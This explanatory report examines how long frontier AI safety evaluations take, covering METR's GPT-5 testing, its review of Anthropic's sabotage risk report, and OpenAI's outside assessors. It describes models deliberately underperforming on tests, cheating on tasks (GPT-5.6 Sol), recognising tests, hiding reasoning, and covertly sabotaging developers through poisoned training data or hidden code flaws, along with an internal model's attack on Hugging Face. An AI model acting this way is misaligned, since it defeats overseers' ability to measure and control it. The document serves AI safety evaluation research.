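METR also said that a sufficiently capable model could have undermined the tests, and so the argument, by deliberately underperforming, because METR had taken no rigorous precautions against this. METR thought a model could do this undetected only after a sudden jump in its abilities, in the tools available to it, or in how far its written reasoning differed from its real reasoning. It considered such a jump unlikely, largely because of what OpenAI had told it. If OpenAI was wrong about the training, the 789 clean runs would be much weaker evidence.

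Three weeks of testing therefore supported a fairly strong conclusion about a model well short of the danger level, provided that the developer's statements were true. METR said the background information from OpenAI made it much more confident than it had been in its earlier pre-deployment evaluations. It expected that models closer to the danger level would need much more rigorous methods, perhaps including fine-tuning to bring out their abilities.

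### How long the conclusion lasted

METR later pointed out a flaw in its margin for GPT-5. The margin covered further development as long as the improvement was no larger than the previous one, which is close to saying that later models would be safe if they weren't much more capable. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR based the margin on time instead, and asked what OpenAI might build in the next six months.

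METR estimated how fast the time horizons of OpenAI's models were growing, and simulated many plausible growth rates and starting points. It also assumed that OpenAI might already have had an equally capable model in internal use 60 days earlier. The 97.5th percentile of the simulated results was a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR thought that most reasonable extrapolations would stay below 20 hours. At that level, a model would still fail at least half the time on a task such as rebuilding a video game by playing it.

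METR could make this forecast in a two-week evaluation because it had collected the trend data over several years. But it had few test tasks as long as those the forecast covered. Even a hypothetical agent that matched the best result any model had achieved on each task would have had a horizon of only about 10 hours, or about 15 and a half without the tasks METR thought were flawed. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max failed all five attempts at each of two software projects that would take a person more than 20 hours. The 20-hour limit also depended partly on confidential information from OpenAI, so readers can't fully check it. And METR warned that an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in computing power could break the trend.

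The six months ended in May 2026. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, its usual method put the model within the 20-hour limit, but excluding the runs in which the model cheated put it far above the limit. After ten months of progress, the same tests could no longer show that OpenAI's best model was below 20 hours. To show that, METR would have needed longer tasks, which take time to build, and a fix for the cheating.

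### Ten weeks on a written argument

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a "very low" but not negligible risk of sabotage, and asked METR to review it. Anthropic defined sabotage as actions that a misaligned model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report covers nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors or inserting hidden flaws in code. Anthropic relied on the general claims that Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning on them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

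According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the official review began on 20 August, when Anthropic shared a draft. METR received the final version on 26 October and dated its review 28 October, 69 days after it started. Anthropic had already deployed both models, so this was not pre-release testing. METR ran no major new tests and spent the time reading unredacted documents, asking questions and responding to revisions.

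One of those questions led Anthropic to revise parts of the report. METR asked how far Anthropic's training might have pushed the model to hide its reasoning. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible, but when METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that it might not have been. METR had relied on a similar assurance from OpenAI about GPT-5 without verifying it. OpenAI's assurance may well have been right, but Anthropic apparently gave its first answer in good faith too, and that answer may have been wrong.

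The review process removed other problems. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. In one of the remaining disagreements, METR thought that Opus 4 might have learned to recognise tests, or to avoid mentioning misaligned goals, without reasoning about it in writing. METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, mainly because of experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited capabilities. The same disagreement would have mattered more for a more capable model.

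Even in ten weeks, METR could not do everything it wanted. It had planned to interview Anthropic employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentations, but had done only one interview when it wrote the review. It found no substantial inconsistencies in that interview.

METR's next large exercise covered four companies and took about as long. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), a machine-generated summary whose details may be unreliable, divides it into four overlapping phases. From late February to mid-March, companies supplied their most capable internal models and answered questionnaires. METR ran evaluations and wrote private reports until early April. The companies spent April approving what METR could disclose, and METR prepared the public report by mid-May. If these dates are right, approval and publication took about as long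 as the evaluation.

The conclusion was also more guarded than the one about GPT-5. According to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, from the campaigning newsletter secureainow, METR found that AI agents lacked the judgement and reliability to keep an unauthorised operation going against a serious investigation. That is reassuring only if someone at the company would notice the operation and investigate it.

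### Assessors inside OpenAI

A test just before launch comes too late to prevent harms that a model could cause during internal use. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases before large training runs continue, which would move the safety argument earlier. The company had put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold in August to "establish more evidence of alignment" before proceeding, according to Help Net Security.

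On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations that will examine its models and safeguards. thezvi gives the terms:

| Assessor | Subject | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months, with a team of six |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not stated |
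| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | Analysis of the inner workings of models during training | Not stated |

Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. These claims concern what the models tend to do and whether anyone would notice, not whether the models are capable of subversion. The claims also depend on each other, because finding no subversion in tests or internal use would mean much less if a model's reasoning could go undetected.

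The claim about training covers many of the same points as the assurances METR accepted for GPT-5. Apollo will have access to selected training data and to records of changes OpenAI made during training, so it can check the claim directly. If Apollo started on the day of the announcement, it would finish in mid-March 2027.

An earlier inquiry into the Hugging Face attack involved roughly 18 person-days at OpenAI. Two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days there, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

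| Effort | People | Working days | Person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face inquiry, time on site | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| Five people for one week (illustration) | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Five people for 20 business days (illustration) | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Apollo's assessment | 6 | About 85 | About 500 |

Apollo would have about 125 person-days for each of its four claims. Under the European Code's example of 20 business days, a team of five would have only 100 for a whole evaluation. These counts assume that everyone works full time, and they leave out work by AI. The Hugging Face investigators had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

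Access may limit Apollo more than time does. In September, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

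OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it may tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

These terms are better than not disclosing what is missing, but they leave a problem that more months of testing won't fix. According to thezvi, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. An employee who knew the company had skipped a step would be the obvious source, but Apollo would have limited freedom to speak to that person or report what they said.

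### Whether three weeks finds only obvious problems

In three weeks of work on GPT-5, METR identified tasks that the model really could not do, found that it sometimes recognised tests, and wrote a safety argument with a stated margin. This is a partial counterexample to the claim by Charnock and colleagues that such short testing windows usually reveal only the obvious problems.

METR managed this because it used a task suite and method it had already built. Short windows worked poorly when evaluators needed something new, as Apollo did for Claude Opus 4.6. A more accurate claim is that three weeks is usually too short to build and run a new kind of test.

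Time is one of three things that Charnock and colleagues consider, along with access to the model and information about it. They propose three levels of access:

- **AL1** lets evaluators send prompts and read the answers, with minimal information about the model. It might suit a minor update or a low-risk model.
- **AL2** adds limited access to the model's internals, some fine-tuning and substantial information. It might suit a significant jump in capability.
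- **AL3** gives full access to the internals and comprehensive information. It might suit a step-change in capability, or a launch decision that depends on the results.

METR's access to GPT-5 was close to the lowest level. Charnock and colleagues class reading a model's reasoning as part of basic access, and they cite OpenAI's assurance to METR as an example of minimal information about internal tests. A careful safety argument was still possible because GPT-5 was far from the threshold. METR thought it might need fine-tuning to test more dangerous models, which belongs to a higher level of access, AL2, so a longer window with the same access would not have been enough for those models.

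These cases suggest a rough scale. It is an inference from a handful of evaluations, not a standard that evaluators or regulators have adopted.

| Testing time | What it can support | What the argument depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Days | The model has a particular ability, or does about as well on existing tests as a model already judged acceptable | Tests that are ready and work on the new model |
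| Two to four weeks | The model is well short of a dangerous ability, with a stated margin | Tests that are still hard for the model, a wide gap, and the developer's word about training |
| Months | A model near a threshold stays below it, or the developer's claims about training and monitoring are true | New tests, deeper access, and freedom to question staff and publish |

The scale shows the strongest safety argument that each length of testing could support if the testers used the time well. A month of tests that the model recognises as tests may support a weaker argument than a week of tests that it doesn't. The entry for a model near a threshold is the least certain, because none of the long efforts described here tested such a model before release. Anthropic's report covered models that METR considered far from dangerous, and Apollo has not yet published its findings.

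### When a short window is enough

Developers have several reasonable replies to the complaint that testing windows are too short.

Evaluators build many of their tests before they see a new model. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes a set of tests that simulate a model helping with safety work inside an AI company. The institute shared early results in November 2025 and has since expanded the tests. It can start using them as soon as it gets a new model, which helps as long as the tests remain hard and convincing.

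A safety argument based on a model's inability to cause harm can stop holding quite suddenly. In December 2025, Apollo Research judged GPT-5.2 unlikely to be capable of causing catastrophic harm through scheming, according to its *Scheming research*. GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released the following February, scored almost perfectly on Apollo's tests of whether a model can sabotage AI research and did better than people, so its score can't support a claim of inability.

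Many releases are also small updates, so a developer can reuse most of the safety argument for the previous model. METR reused most of its argument for GPT-5 when it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose time horizon was about 18% longer. But three increases of 18% in a row would have exceeded METR's margin for GPT-5, although each would have looked minor compared with the model before it. Developers can therefore reuse an argument if testers measure each update against the last model they examined thoroughly, but not after a large jump, when the old argument no longer covers the new model.

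Tests of earlier checkpoints also count as evidence, unless the developer changes the model a lot afterwards. On SecureBio's test of knowledge about human pathogens, a version of GPT-5 dated 13 July 2025 scored 53.7%, and one dated 26 July, without the training to refuse harmful requests, scored 42.9%. That difference is more than twice the gap between the 13 July version and o3. The lower score for the version without refusal training is unexpected, because testers usually use such versions to find the upper limit of what a model can do. If a model is far from a threshold, the conclusion can hold despite differences like this, but near a threshold they could change it.

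A developer can also release a model in stages and continue testing between them, much as OpenAI did inside the company with its long-running model. For this to replace testing before release, the developer has to watch the early users closely, be able to withdraw access, and decide beforehand what would make it stop. Staging works well against the risk that customers will misuse a model, since the company can begin with customers it trusts. It offers little protection against harm a model causes during internal use, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, or against an attacker who steals the model.

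### Whether developers would wait

The strongest safety arguments would show, in a form outsiders can audit, that the risk of catastrophe is very low. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, discusses them in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short* (2025). He thinks companies probably couldn't produce such arguments if AI progress is fast, and probably wouldn't stop developing their models if they failed to.

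Recent launch dates give some support to his doubts about time. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 just 73 days before Opus 4.6. METR's review of the sabotage report took 69 days, not counting the time Anthropic spent writing the first draft, and Apollo's four months is about seven weeks longer than the gap between the launches. At that pace, a developer that waited for a thorough review of each model would often have its next model ready before the review ended.

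In 2026, OpenAI paused training and shelved a release over safety concerns, which is some evidence against the claim that companies won't hold back. But the training pauses lasted days or weeks, and OpenAI did not say it had waited for a complete safety case before resuming. A safety case that took months to complete would be a much harder test of its willingness to wait.

Developers can keep up with new models by writing a safety argument that also covers future ones. Anthropic's sabotage report defines a range of models to which its conclusion applies, and METR agreed that the risk would also be low for other models within that range. A developer could then spend months on one thorough argument and only a few weeks checking that each new model falls within its range. But the argument would stop applying after a large jump in capability, when the developer would most need a new one and would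 probably be under the most pressure to launch.
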